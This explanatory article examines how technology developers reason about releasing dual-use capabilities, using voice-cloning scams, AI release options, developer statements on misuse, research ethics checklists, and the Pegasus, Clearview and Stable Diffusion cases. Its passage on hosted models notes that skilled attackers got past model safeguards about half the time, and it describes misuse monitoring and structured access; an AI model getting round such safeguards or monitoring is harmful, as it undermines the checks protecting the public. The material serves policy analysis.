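# Company responsibility for foreseeable misuse: how technology developers reason about releasing a capability that others could turn to harm

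## What are dual-use technology, foreseeable misuse and release?

Company responsibility for foreseeable misuse is what a technology's developer owes to other people when it can expect some users to do harm with it. It covers whether to release the technology, who should get it, what protections it should have, and what the company should do after harm occurs. The issue arises for face recognition, spyware and file-sharing software. It has become especially pressing for artificial intelligence (AI) because one model can do many different things and because, as Solaiman observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the organisations that build these systems largely decide for themselves how to release them.

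Voice cloning programs, for example, use recordings of a person speaking to turn any typed sentence into speech in that person's voice. Allen Braude, who works in communications in Toronto, has a form of ALS, an incurable disease that affected his speech muscles first. In *How AI Gave Me My Voice Back*, Braude recounts sending the company ElevenLabs 48 minutes of old recordings. Two days later, his phone could speak in the voice he had lost, and he used it to deliver his wedding vows. He now relies on the clone completely because nobody can understand his unaided speech.

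Thieves have used the same kind of program. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*, describes how a caller told Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, that a drug cartel had her daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro, whose daughter had been at work all day, followed the caller's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico.

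Patients and scammers both want voice-cloning software to produce a close likeness from little source material. Space Daily reported the case of Ezekiel, a British patient with motor neurone disease (the family of illnesses that includes ALS), who could find only eight muffled seconds of her old voice, with a television on in the background. The firm helping her had asked for an hour of audio, but ElevenLabs' technology worked with the eight seconds. The security company McAfee, whose tests Arshad cites, needed only three seconds to get an 85% match to a speaker, and a scammer can take three seconds from a video on Instagram. A developer therefore cannot prevent the fraud by making the cloning worse without also failing Ezekiel, so it has to control who uses the program and whose voices they clone.

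A dual-use capability is something a technology can do that has both beneficial and harmful uses. Voice cloning is one example. The abilities of a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, are another. Solaiman lists grammar correction and translation as beneficial uses, and phishing and spam as harmful ones. Almost any general-purpose tool is dual-use in this sense, so the label alone is little help in deciding whether to release one. That decision depends on how the benefits and harms compare and what the maker can do about the harms.

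### Intended use, accident and misuse

Braude's use of his clone for his wedding vows is an intended use, meaning one the product is made for. An accident happens when someone uses the product as intended and the result is still wrong. Braude once left an "s" out of "mousse", and his clone said that he enjoyed eating mouse. People laughed, but a similar typo in the dose of a drug might have been dangerous.

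The fake kidnapping is foreseeable misuse, meaning harmful use that the maker did not intend but could reasonably have expected. *Fortune* magazine, where Arshad's article appeared, has reported since 2023 on scammers who imitate relatives with cloned voices, so a company selling a cloning service in 2026 can hardly claim to be surprised by such scams. No company could have predicted the call to Del Mastro, but the misuse was foreseeable because a company could have predicted calls of that kind.

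Whether a misuse is foreseeable depends on when the question is asked. An example of unforeseeable misuse has to come from the past, because anyone who can describe a future misuse has already foreseen it. The eight seconds of audio used to recreate Ezekiel's voice came from a 1990s home video. If a fraudster had used that tape to clone the voice, the camcorder's maker would have supplied a necessary part of the fraud, but no reasonable amount of thought in the 1990s would have led it to plan for voice cloning. A company that hosts family videos today can foresee that misuse, because voice cloning now exists.

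The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13). The term covers any use that departs from the system's "intended purpose" but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the system's interaction with other software, whether or not that software is AI. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose by what the provider has written about the system, including its instructions, technical documents, advertising and sales material.

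The definition of misuse is broader than the word's everyday meaning. It requires neither malice nor harm, so it covers careless and confused users as well as criminals. The word "reasonably" leaves unclear how likely the behaviour must be and how hard the provider must look for it, which are the points where a company would most like precision. General-purpose models, which the Act describes as able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, add a further difficulty. If a company advertises a model for nearly everything, the intended purpose excludes very little, and the company's own terms of use largely determine what counts as misuse.

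### Harm already done and harm still to prevent

People use "responsible" in two senses that are easily confused. After the fraud, Del Mastro can ask who is to blame and who should repay her. Before the fraud, one can ask what care the seller of a cloning tool should take, and that question still applies after release for as long as the seller can act. A company that is careless for years without anyone coming to harm owes no compensation, but it has still done something wrong.

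The difference matters in practice because blaming a company for a particular harm requires tracing that harm to its product. Arshad's account names no cloning tool, and Del Mastro does not expect to see her money again. Solaiman warned that a system's effects may be difficult to trace back to it once it is in use. A company's care can be judged without such tracing. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, for which its researchers tried the products themselves. With the products of four companies, including ElevenLabs, they could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. Those four only asked users to tick a box declaring that they had the legal right to the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

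Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe a kind of accountability that goes well beyond foreseeable misuse. In their account, innovators are answerable in the present for the motives driving their work, as well as for the consequences of past actions. This includes effects nobody could have foreseen in detail, if they arise from the decision to push technology in one direction rather than another. A company might fairly object that this standard leaves every choice of research open to blame.

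Causing a harm also differs from enabling it. The caller caused Del Mastro's loss. Whoever supplied the cloning tool enabled it, but so did the telephone company and the wire service, and few people would blame those two just for providing their services. Enabling a harm is therefore not enough, by itself, to justify blame. The case against a supplier is stronger when its contribution was specific to the harm, when it knew of the danger, and when it could easily have prevented the harm. Researchers disagree about how far this responsibility extends. In a survey that Solaiman cites, about half of those working on language technology held that developers bear ethical responsibility for the misuse of systems they release.

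The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, treats causing and enabling harm as separate offences. It bans AI systems that produce sexual imagery of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A deployer (anyone using a system other than privately) breaks the ban only by using the system for that purpose. A supplier breaks it if the system is meant to produce such material. A supplier also breaks it, even without intending such material, if the system's design makes the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are measures that make misuse harder, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Their adequacy depends on what misuse is reasonably foreseeable, and they are expected to correct misuse that people observe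 or report as well as prevent it. A supplier with adequate safeguards can thus stay within the law even if a user gets round them.

### The range of release options

Release means any step that gives people outside the company access to a capability. Solaiman describes six levels of release on a gradient: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through a programming interface (API), downloadable, and fully open. Public argument often treats release as a choice between only "open" and "closed". At several of the six levels, a company can also limit access to people it has vetted, which is called trusted access. OpenAI chose trusted access in 2024 for Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model.

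The options differ most in what they leave the company able to do afterwards.

| Option | What the company can still observe | What it can still change | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use, by its own staff | Everything | Everything, unless the model leaks |
| Vetted partners, on the company's servers | Each partner's activity, though not a shared screen or password | The model, its safeguards and each partner's permissions | Any partner's access |
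| Staged release | The effects of one stage before the next begins | The timing and content of later stages | Later stages, and earlier ones only if it hosts them |
| Hosted service or API | Accounts, requests and outputs | The model, filters and usage limits, for everyone at once | An account or the whole service |
| Open weights | Download counts and public reports | Future versions only | Its own download page, but no copies |

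A company that keeps a model internal has the most control over it but learns the least about how strangers will use it, and outsiders see only the samples the company picks. With a staged release, a company tries to learn some of this at lower risk. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, and studied possible harms between releases. This method depends on keeping each later stage private until the company chooses to release it. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the model later, but the model leaked after 12 days.

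Hosting gives a company the most control over a product after release. When critics pointed to the risk of disinformation from Meta's language model Galactica, the company took down the public demonstration within three days. An API also lets a developer track users and cap how much each can generate. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this approach structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. These controls do not make a hosted model secure. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

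With open weights, the company publishes the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. Users can then switch off content filters without the company seeing. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to allegations that people put Meta's open models to military use despite an explicit ban in the licence, and concludes that such terms give little practical protection. The EU AI Act distinguishes "withdrawal", which stops a system from reaching further customers, from "recall", which gets it back from those who have it or disables it. A company can withdraw open weights, in the sense that it can delete its own download page, but it cannot recall them. Vetting the people who download, which *Beyond the Binary* suggests for some advanced models, limits who gets the weights, but the company still cannot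 retrieve a file that a vetted researcher passes on.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the release of a model from access to it, meaning whether people can in practice use what is available. Because access also affects risk, the table is not a ranking from safe to dangerous. By the paper's estimate, running Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B in early 2025 took at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. A free, easy-to-use hosted app has no such barrier, so it may put a capability within reach of many more unskilled wrongdoers. Small open models, some of which run on a laptop, combine easy access with no oversight. How much a release matters also depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing technology already makes possible.

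Control also has drawbacks for honest users. Solaiman's main argument for openness is that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies and keeps outside researchers from examining what those companies build. Individual users can be harmed too. A company that keeps a patient's voice on its server can cut off a fraudster, but it can also cut off the patient, by mistake or because the product is no longer profitable.

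### Collingridge's dilemma

Companies could choose among these options more easily if they knew beforehand what people would do with a technology. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard account of why they usually do not in *The social control of technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but, in the passage that Genus and Stirling quote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". In the stock example, the car, hardly anyone in 1908 could have predicted the harm from leaded petrol, and by the time people understood what cars did to the air, whole cities depended on them.

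The two halves of the dilemma are connected because the process that reveals a technology's effects also takes away control over it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that these effects become evident only as people build the technology into products, use it at scale and come to rely on it.

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions easy to correct rather than to seek better forecasts. The remedies that Genus and Stirling list include keeping several options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and managing how deeply society comes to depend on it. For AI, this approach favours releasing a model in steps and on the company's own servers, where the company can still correct a mistake. A company that publishes the weights of an untried model gives up that ability when it knows least about the model. Many AI companies also try to settle part of the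 question in advance by publishing a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that particular capabilities require before the company develops a model further or releases it.

The dilemma is a weaker excuse than it seems. Genus and Stirling note that knowledge of similar past decisions can prevent big mistakes even when nobody yet has experience with the new technology. Criminals impersonated relatives over the telephone long before they had AI, so the makers of cloning tools had a precedent from the start. By March 2025 they also had two years of news reports about cloned voices. The four companies that Consumer Reports faulted still relied on a ticked box as a safeguard, although they were selling online services that they could have changed at any time.

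## What do developers say when asked about wider implications?

Some developers of voice-cloning sites have users tick a box promising not to misuse the tool, which implies that any fraud is the user's fault. Developers have several other answers to the question of misuse, and most of their public statements combine two or more. Each answer depends on a factual claim that outsiders could check, but developers rarely supply the evidence.

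### Answers that leave the decision to someone else

In September 2022, a few weeks after Stability AI published its image generator Stable Diffusion, chief executive Emad Mostaque told *The Verge* that people were themselves responsible for using the technology ethically and legally. He expected only a very small percentage of uses to be bad. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) describe the older idea behind this answer, that technology is neutral because people can put it to good or bad uses that nobody can predict. They add that researchers rarely defend neutrality outright in print and more often make related claims, for instance that social effects lie outside their expertise.

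Developers who call their tools neutral assume that their own choices have little effect on how much harm users do. That is false if a design change can reduce misuse without affecting honest users. The extra steps that Consumer Reports found at Descript and Resemble AI suggest that such changes exist, although the testers measured how hard cloning was, not how much fraud followed. Mostaque's percentage could be correct and still be of little use, since a tenth of one per cent of a billion images is a million. Percentages also can't settle the moral question of whether the user's guilt excuses the company.

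Another answer is that a rival would build the technology anyway. OpenAI predicted in its plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that AI with advanced hacking abilities would "almost certainly" become available worldwide. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a similar view of governments in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He said he found it hard to imagine the United States and China slowing down much when the technology had so much economic and military value (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

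The argument that a rival will release the capability anyway holds only if somebody else will soon offer it to the same people, with safeguards no better. The evidence would be a record of how many months passed before a comparable model appeared, and of its price and restrictions. OpenAI wrote only that leading American labs were unlikely to keep such abilities to themselves "for long". If that means two months, holding back achieves little, but two years would be enough to repair a great deal of software.

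Companies also say that governments should decide. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that outside experts test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model whose risks it found unacceptable, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Anthropic had previously concentrated on measures such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs. Amodei cited Collingridge's dilemma as the reason for not seeking stricter rules on models sooner, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real risks and burdened companies needlessly.

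This answer assumes that officials can judge a model competently and can act before the harm is done. Amodei's own essay gives reason to doubt that they can act in time, since it puts the first government actions at least a year behind the technology. Appealing to government also commits a company to little when no law exists, so it matters whether the company supports a specific rule that would bind it. Anthropic can point to evidence of such support. Amodei named three state transparency laws that the company had supported, and promised substantial money for the new proposals. Until a regulator exists, the proposal leaves Anthropic to decide what to do with a dangerous model.

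### Answers that accept some risk and claim to contain it

Meta announced its safety framework in February 2025. In *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the company promised to guard against catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and to consider the technology's benefits. Checking whether a particular release's benefits outweigh its harms requires an estimate of both, compared with the next best option, such as offering the same model as a hosted service. Meta published no figure for either. It also declared that open-sourcing AI was "not optional", which is a strange conclusion to reach before weighing the benefits and harms of any particular model.

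Meta also argued, more specifically, that outsiders who examine an open model help the company find the model's dangers. That may well be true, but Meta cannot recall the flawed version, so what they find mainly improves the next model. Even when a release does more good than harm overall, the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit. Braude got his voice back, but that does not compensate Del Mastro for losing $5,400.

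Most AI companies add that they forbid misuse and have safeguards against it. At the CFR event, Amodei said he expected that, perhaps within the year, Anthropic's models would let an unskilled person do work with dangerous pathogens that then required a doctorate in virology. The company planned to train the models to refuse a narrow set of tasks, even when the user claimed to be a Stanford student doing coursework. In 2026, OpenAI described several layers of safeguards for its cyber models: refusals, misuse classifiers (separate models that detect harmful requests), identity checks for people who want fewer restrictions, and the power to reduce or remove a user's access later.

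Developers who cite these measures imply that the measures stop users who would do serious harm, not just the lazy ones. A company could support this claim by publishing how often skilled testers get past the safeguards, what share of known misuse its monitoring caught, and how long an abuser stayed active, but a sentence in its terms of use is not evidence.

In October 2022, six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree, published an open letter against putting weapons on general-purpose robots. They promised not to arm their own robots or help others to do so, to review customers' intended uses where possible, and to look for technical features that would make arming a robot harder. They did not object to the weapons that states already used for defence and law enforcement.

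The promise about the companies' own conduct is easy to check, because a single signatory selling an armed robot would break it. The promise about customers is much looser, because a buyer can attach a gun long after the review, and "where possible" lets the seller decide how thoroughly to check. The letter also bound only its six signatories, which did not include Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots that had exhibited one carrying a rifle a year earlier.

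The last answer in this group is that the company held the product back. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the one to set off a race. Amodei believed the delay had hurt Anthropic commercially, since it came just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

That story reflects well on Anthropic only if the model was fit to sell, safety was the actual reason for waiting, and the wait achieved something. Dated internal records could settle the first two points. On the third, the delay kept Anthropic from starting a race, but ChatGPT started one in November 2022. It also matters that Amodei told the story more than two years later, when the interviewer asked how Anthropic would answer a cynic who called its mission marketing.

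### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's best-known answer is iterative deployment. It releases a series of steadily stronger models, rather than keeping the technology private until it is finished, so that it can learn from real use. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition also gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put rules in place. The evidence for the claim that the company learns from releases is very different from the evidence for the claim that they help society adapt.

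The claim about learning has good support. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told CFR that nobody truly knows what models are capable of "until they're deployed to a million people". For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities. Eighteen had seen their work produce unintended consequences after they tested or deployed it. One had put a language-processing demo online, expecting few visitors. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it.

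The argument that developers learn from releasing a model supports hosted services far better than open weights, because the developer of a hosted service can still apply what it learns. The argument also assumes that dangers first appear in a mild form. Amodei hoped that if someone might do evil with "model six", some early signs would show in "model five". A capability that arrives in one jump gives no such warning. In 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", which sounds like more than a small step in capability.

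The claim about adaptation is weaker. In March 2025, after the public had been using ChatGPT for more than two years, Amodei told CFR that most people still thought of AI as chatbots and did not know "what's about to hit them". He sells AI and so has reasons to call it momentous, which makes his remark slightly less reliable. Even so, he accepts the case for learning from deployment, and he was reporting that exposure to the product had not taught people what was coming.

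OpenAI reports that users send ChatGPT over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam, and offers this as evidence that people are adapting. It also reports more than 900 million weekly users, so that is about one such message a month for every 60 users. The count does not measure how often ChatGPT was right or how many people kept their money.

Defenders may also adapt more slowly than attackers. According to OpenAI, many smaller hospitals, school districts and water utilities cannot run advanced cyber models, and defenders in general struggle with old software and irregular security updates. Criminals can do real damage with mid-range models, so a release to everyone at once might help attackers first. In 2026 OpenAI responded with a trusted access programme that gives defenders more capable and less restricted models, with stricter vetting as capability grows. The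 programme would be easier to justify if OpenAI had stated what defenders must achieve before everyone else gets the same abilities, but the plan contains no such condition.

Early release may reduce the time it is meant to give society. If each new model makes rivals hurry, models arrive closer together than they would have if the first company had waited. This effect is hard to measure because progress would have continued anyway. Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. A comparison of rivals' schedules before and after ChatGPT would have to separate that trend from the effect of the launch.

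### What researchers write when a form asks them

Executives choose which questions to answer in public, so research papers are better evidence. One can take a whole set of papers and count how many discuss wider implications. Many also come from companies. In the sample that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with at least one corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

That sample consisted of the 100 most cited papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and recorded how it justified the project and whether it mentioned possible harm. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society or effect on it. One paper discussed negative effects, and one more mentioned that they were possible. Ninety-six presented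 performance as a virtue. Highly cited papers are not typical, and a faster training method has no obvious victim. Still, 98 of the 100 papers did not mention negative effects at all, which is a lot for a technology with this much influence.

NeurIPS then required every paper at its 2020 conference to include a statement of broader impact covering both good and bad consequences. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. Around 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% among theory papers and 1% among papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

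To compare how much authors wrote about good and bad effects, Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They call this a crude measure. An author can, for example, describe curing a disease without using any word for "positive". They also cite Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 of the statements more closely and found the same tilt. Some authors left out harms, mentioned them only briefly or denied that there were any. Bias came up in 24% of that sample and privacy in 19%. In a survey that Ashurst and colleagues also cite, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement.

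The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. The paper discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of its authors had worked mainly on that analysis. So a company can give a thorough answer when it pays people to work one out. Papers written entirely in industry opted out slightly less often than academic ones, 7% against 11%, though the 7% amounts to eight papers.

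NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist that included a question about negative effects. The organisers of the 2021 conference explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that the 2020 statements had not counted towards the page limit, but any discussion of harm now took space from the rest of the paper.

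NeurIPS (2026) still requires authors to complete the checklist but not to write a separate section. Under the conference's code of ethics, they should also consider foreseeable harm from misuse and release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. According to the form, as printed in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), authors should point out any direct path to a harmful application. The form also lists possible remedies, such as restricted release.

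Authors may also answer "no" if they explain why. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, states that it mentions benefits but does not address any negative effects. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do engineering work on recommendation systems, also answers "no", but lists the risks it leaves undiscussed, including unsafe changes to models and unequal effects on users. That answer is more informative than many "yes" answers. These two papers cannot show how common either kind of answer is.

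The best recent evidence comes from a neighbouring field. EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, published the checklists for all the papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social effects of their work. Of the explanations main-track authors gave for answering "no" to a question, 44.9% were empty, too brief or otherwise poor. In 6% of checklists, the answers contradicted each other.

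The 53% figure needs careful interpretation, because Jinnath and Zhao assume that no paper should dismiss its risks, but some papers on grammar may have none worth mentioning. Authors also have a motive to tick "yes" without much thought. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, which found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted at higher rates, though this may be because careful authors write better papers.

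Interviews help explain the thin answers. All 20 researchers interviewed by Do and colleagues called unintended consequences important, but none looked for them proactively. Four admitted to spending no time on them. Some left the matter to policymakers or other people. Some trusted the institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects, although American rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. Others felt that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would bother to misuse their work. One had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the National Security Agency to spy on people, and reasoned, "that is kind of why they were funding us".

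These 20 people were university researchers, though all had some industry experience. The sample is too small for meaningful percentages, and it is uncertain how far the findings apply inside companies. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) noted that very little research had examined how industry researchers deal with the harmful effects of their own work.

### What an informative answer contains

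An answer is useful to an outsider if it names particular misuses, estimates their scale, states a condition under which the company would not release the capability, and identifies the person who decides. The statements above meet these criteria unevenly.

| Statement | Misuses named | Scale | Condition for not releasing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot makers, 2022 | Weapons on robots | None given | No armed robots from the signatories | The companies; no person named |
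| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | None given | Risk thresholds, not spelled out in the announcement | No person named |
| Amodei at CFR, March 2025 | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Tens of millions of people able to cause such harm, up from tens of thousands | No release of a model this capable without refusals and protection from theft | No person named |
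| OpenAI, April 2026 | Phishing, malware, reconnaissance, evading detection | None given | None for a model; abuse can cost a user access | No person named |
| Amodei, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological weapons | Biological weapons that could threaten millions | A government block after outside testing | The government |

Amodei's 2025 figure is the most useful entry in the table because it is specific enough to test, unlike the statement that a technology has great potential and some risks. It was a rough guess made on stage, and it estimates how many people could build such a weapon with a model's help, most of whom would never want to. Researchers could test it by giving unskilled volunteers the model, watching them attempt harmless versions of the steps, and seeing whether the model helps as much as the figure implies.

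A condition for release is informative only if the company could fail to meet it. "We will release when it is safe" doesn't rule anything out, because the company decides afterwards what counted as safe. Anthropic's condition is better, since outsiders can at least ask whether the refusals worked and whether anyone stole the model.

The last column is the emptiest. Companies write about processes, frameworks and commitments without making clear who would have to say no. In academic research, that person is sometimes easier to identify, though not by design. One doctoral student told Do and colleagues about an adviser who had turned down a research idea because of its possible harmful uses, so the student knew whom to ask to explain the decision.

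## How well does the claimed best use describe what happens after release?

The claimed best use of a capability is the beneficial use its developer puts forward when presenting it. Developers presented the spyware Pegasus as a tool for fighting terrorism and crime, Clearview AI's face search as a tool for police work, and the image generator Stable Diffusion as a tool for art. People did use the products in these ways, but the descriptions were poor guides to who would get hurt, and sometimes to who the customers were.

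### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware that takes over a phone and gives its operator the owner's messages, calls, location and microphone. NSO Group, an Israeli company, licenses it to governments. NSO's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) credits its technology with preventing bombings, breaking up drug rings and rescuing kidnapped children. The customers who praise Pegasus in the report are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their stories, but at least one of NSO's 60 customers has probably caught a criminal with it.

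Strong public evidence of another use came in August 2016, when Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He forwarded the messages to researchers instead of opening the link. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) traced the link to NSO and named the UAE government as the likely operator. Mansoor had already been targeted with two other companies' spyware, in 2011 and 2012, so this kind of misuse was foreseeable by 2016.

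NSO adopted a human rights policy in 2019 and a procedure for vetting customers in April 2020, but the vetting did not end the abuse. Lawyers for Salvadoran journalists counted at least 226 attacks on staff of the news outlet El Faro between June 2020 and November 2021 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*).

According to NSO's report, allegations of misuse over three years came to less than 0.5% of the instances in which customers used Pegasus. That figure counts only allegations, and people can't complain about spying they haven't noticed. Product documents that Citizen Lab examined prioritized stealth over almost everything else. NSO also wrote that it could not see how customers used the product. Of the 12 reports of misuse it reviewed in 2020, all but one came from outside whistleblowers, the media or campaign groups. NSO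 cut off the customer in one case.

The percentage could still be right. Less than three weeks after NSO published it, Forbidden Stories' *About the Pegasus Project* (2021) described a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected since 2016. The list included at least 180 journalists, and forensic tests confirmed an infection or attempted infection on 37 phones. NSO denied that the data had any bearing on its customers' targets. If the list is what the reporters believed, 180 out of 50,000 is 0.36%, which is below NSO's half a per cent. The comparison is rough, since selecting a number is not the same as infecting a phone and the list also included lawyers, politicians and campaigners, but it shows that NSO's small percentage is compatible with the reporters' long list of victims.

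WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO over Pegasus attacks on about 1,400 of its users in 2019. In May 2025 a jury awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut this to $4 million that October, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. She reasoned that courts had not yet seen enough cases of smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". She also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, but the order does not bind NSO's customers.

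The final judgment, including compensation, is $4,447,190 (Mealey's, *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit*, 2025). That is about $3,200 for each targeted user, but WhatsApp and Meta receive the money, not the users. NSO appealed, and in May 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) and ten other groups asked the appeals court to protect encryption from Pegasus (CPJ, 2026).

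WhatsApp then accused NSO of breaking the order. It had found 23 new accounts that resembled earlier NSO testing, but would not reveal its detection methods in detail. In October 2026 Hamilton ruled that the evidence was insufficient (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). On 30 September 2026, a California court dismissed a suit against NSO by El Faro's journalists for lack of jurisdiction. The Knight First Amendment Institute announced an appeal in *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

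NSO's account of its product has barely changed. After the 2025 verdict, the company said that government agencies deploy its technology "responsibly" (quoted in Amnesty International's *Global*, 2025).

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI's app compares a photograph of a face with billions of pictures that the company copied from sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. Its co-founder Hoan Ton-That called police work the "best use" of the technology in January 2020, according to Free Speech Project's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI defends use of its controversial technology*. The New York Times had revealed the company's existence to the public that month. Clearview responded to criticism with a code of conduct and a statement that only law enforcement agencies and selected security professionals could use the app.

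For more than a year before that, its investors, clients and friends had been using the app freely. The Irish Times' *Clearview*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that the grocery billionaire John Catsimatidis saw his daughter on a date with a stranger in October 2018. He had a waiter photograph the man, then used the app to identify him within seconds. Catsimatidis also tried the system in one of his shops, where people had been stealing Häagen-Dazs ice cream. Ton-That said investors and partners had received trial accounts to test the technology.

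It is hard to call this misuse by customers, since Clearview handed out the logins. The company also did not begin with police work as its purpose. In 2017 its founders did not know who would pay for face search, and they pitched it to property firms, banks and retailers. Police work was one of several uses they had tried to sell, and it became the claimed best use once the public was watching. The dangers were already known in 2011, when Google's Eric Schmidt said his company would not pursue mass face recognition because the possibilities for misuse were "very concerning".

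Police do use Clearview, though. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations. Ton-That told Massachusetts legislators that over 3,100 American agencies had used the platform and that, to the best of the company's knowledge, it had not caused one false arrest. For that knowledge, the company depends on police forces to report their own mistakes to it. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years, but that figure covers the technology in general and does not show that Clearview was involved in any of them.

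Even if Clearview's technology led to no wrongful arrests, the privacy complaint would remain, because the database includes people no police force is looking for. Some of them sued and agreed to a settlement worth 23% of Clearview's value if the company was sold or listed on the stock market (Biometric Update, *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection*). In July 2026 an appeals court rejected the deal because of problems with the settlement process (Illinois State Bar Association, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, 2026). In October 2026 Clearview was still fighting a fine from the British data protection regulator. The company argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, 2026).

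### Stable Diffusion and Grok

Stability AI presented Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as a way for billions of people to make art. Many people used it that way, but others used it to make images of child sexual abuse. Offenders favoured open models such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, studied a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal under British law.

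Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for version 2, which it released in November 2022. The filtering did not affect the copies of version 1 that people already had, and many users preferred the older model. The company Runway removed its widely used version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after publishing it. The problem has since spread to video. The Internet Watch Foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, but these figures cover all models, so they do not measure how much Stable Diffusion still contributes.

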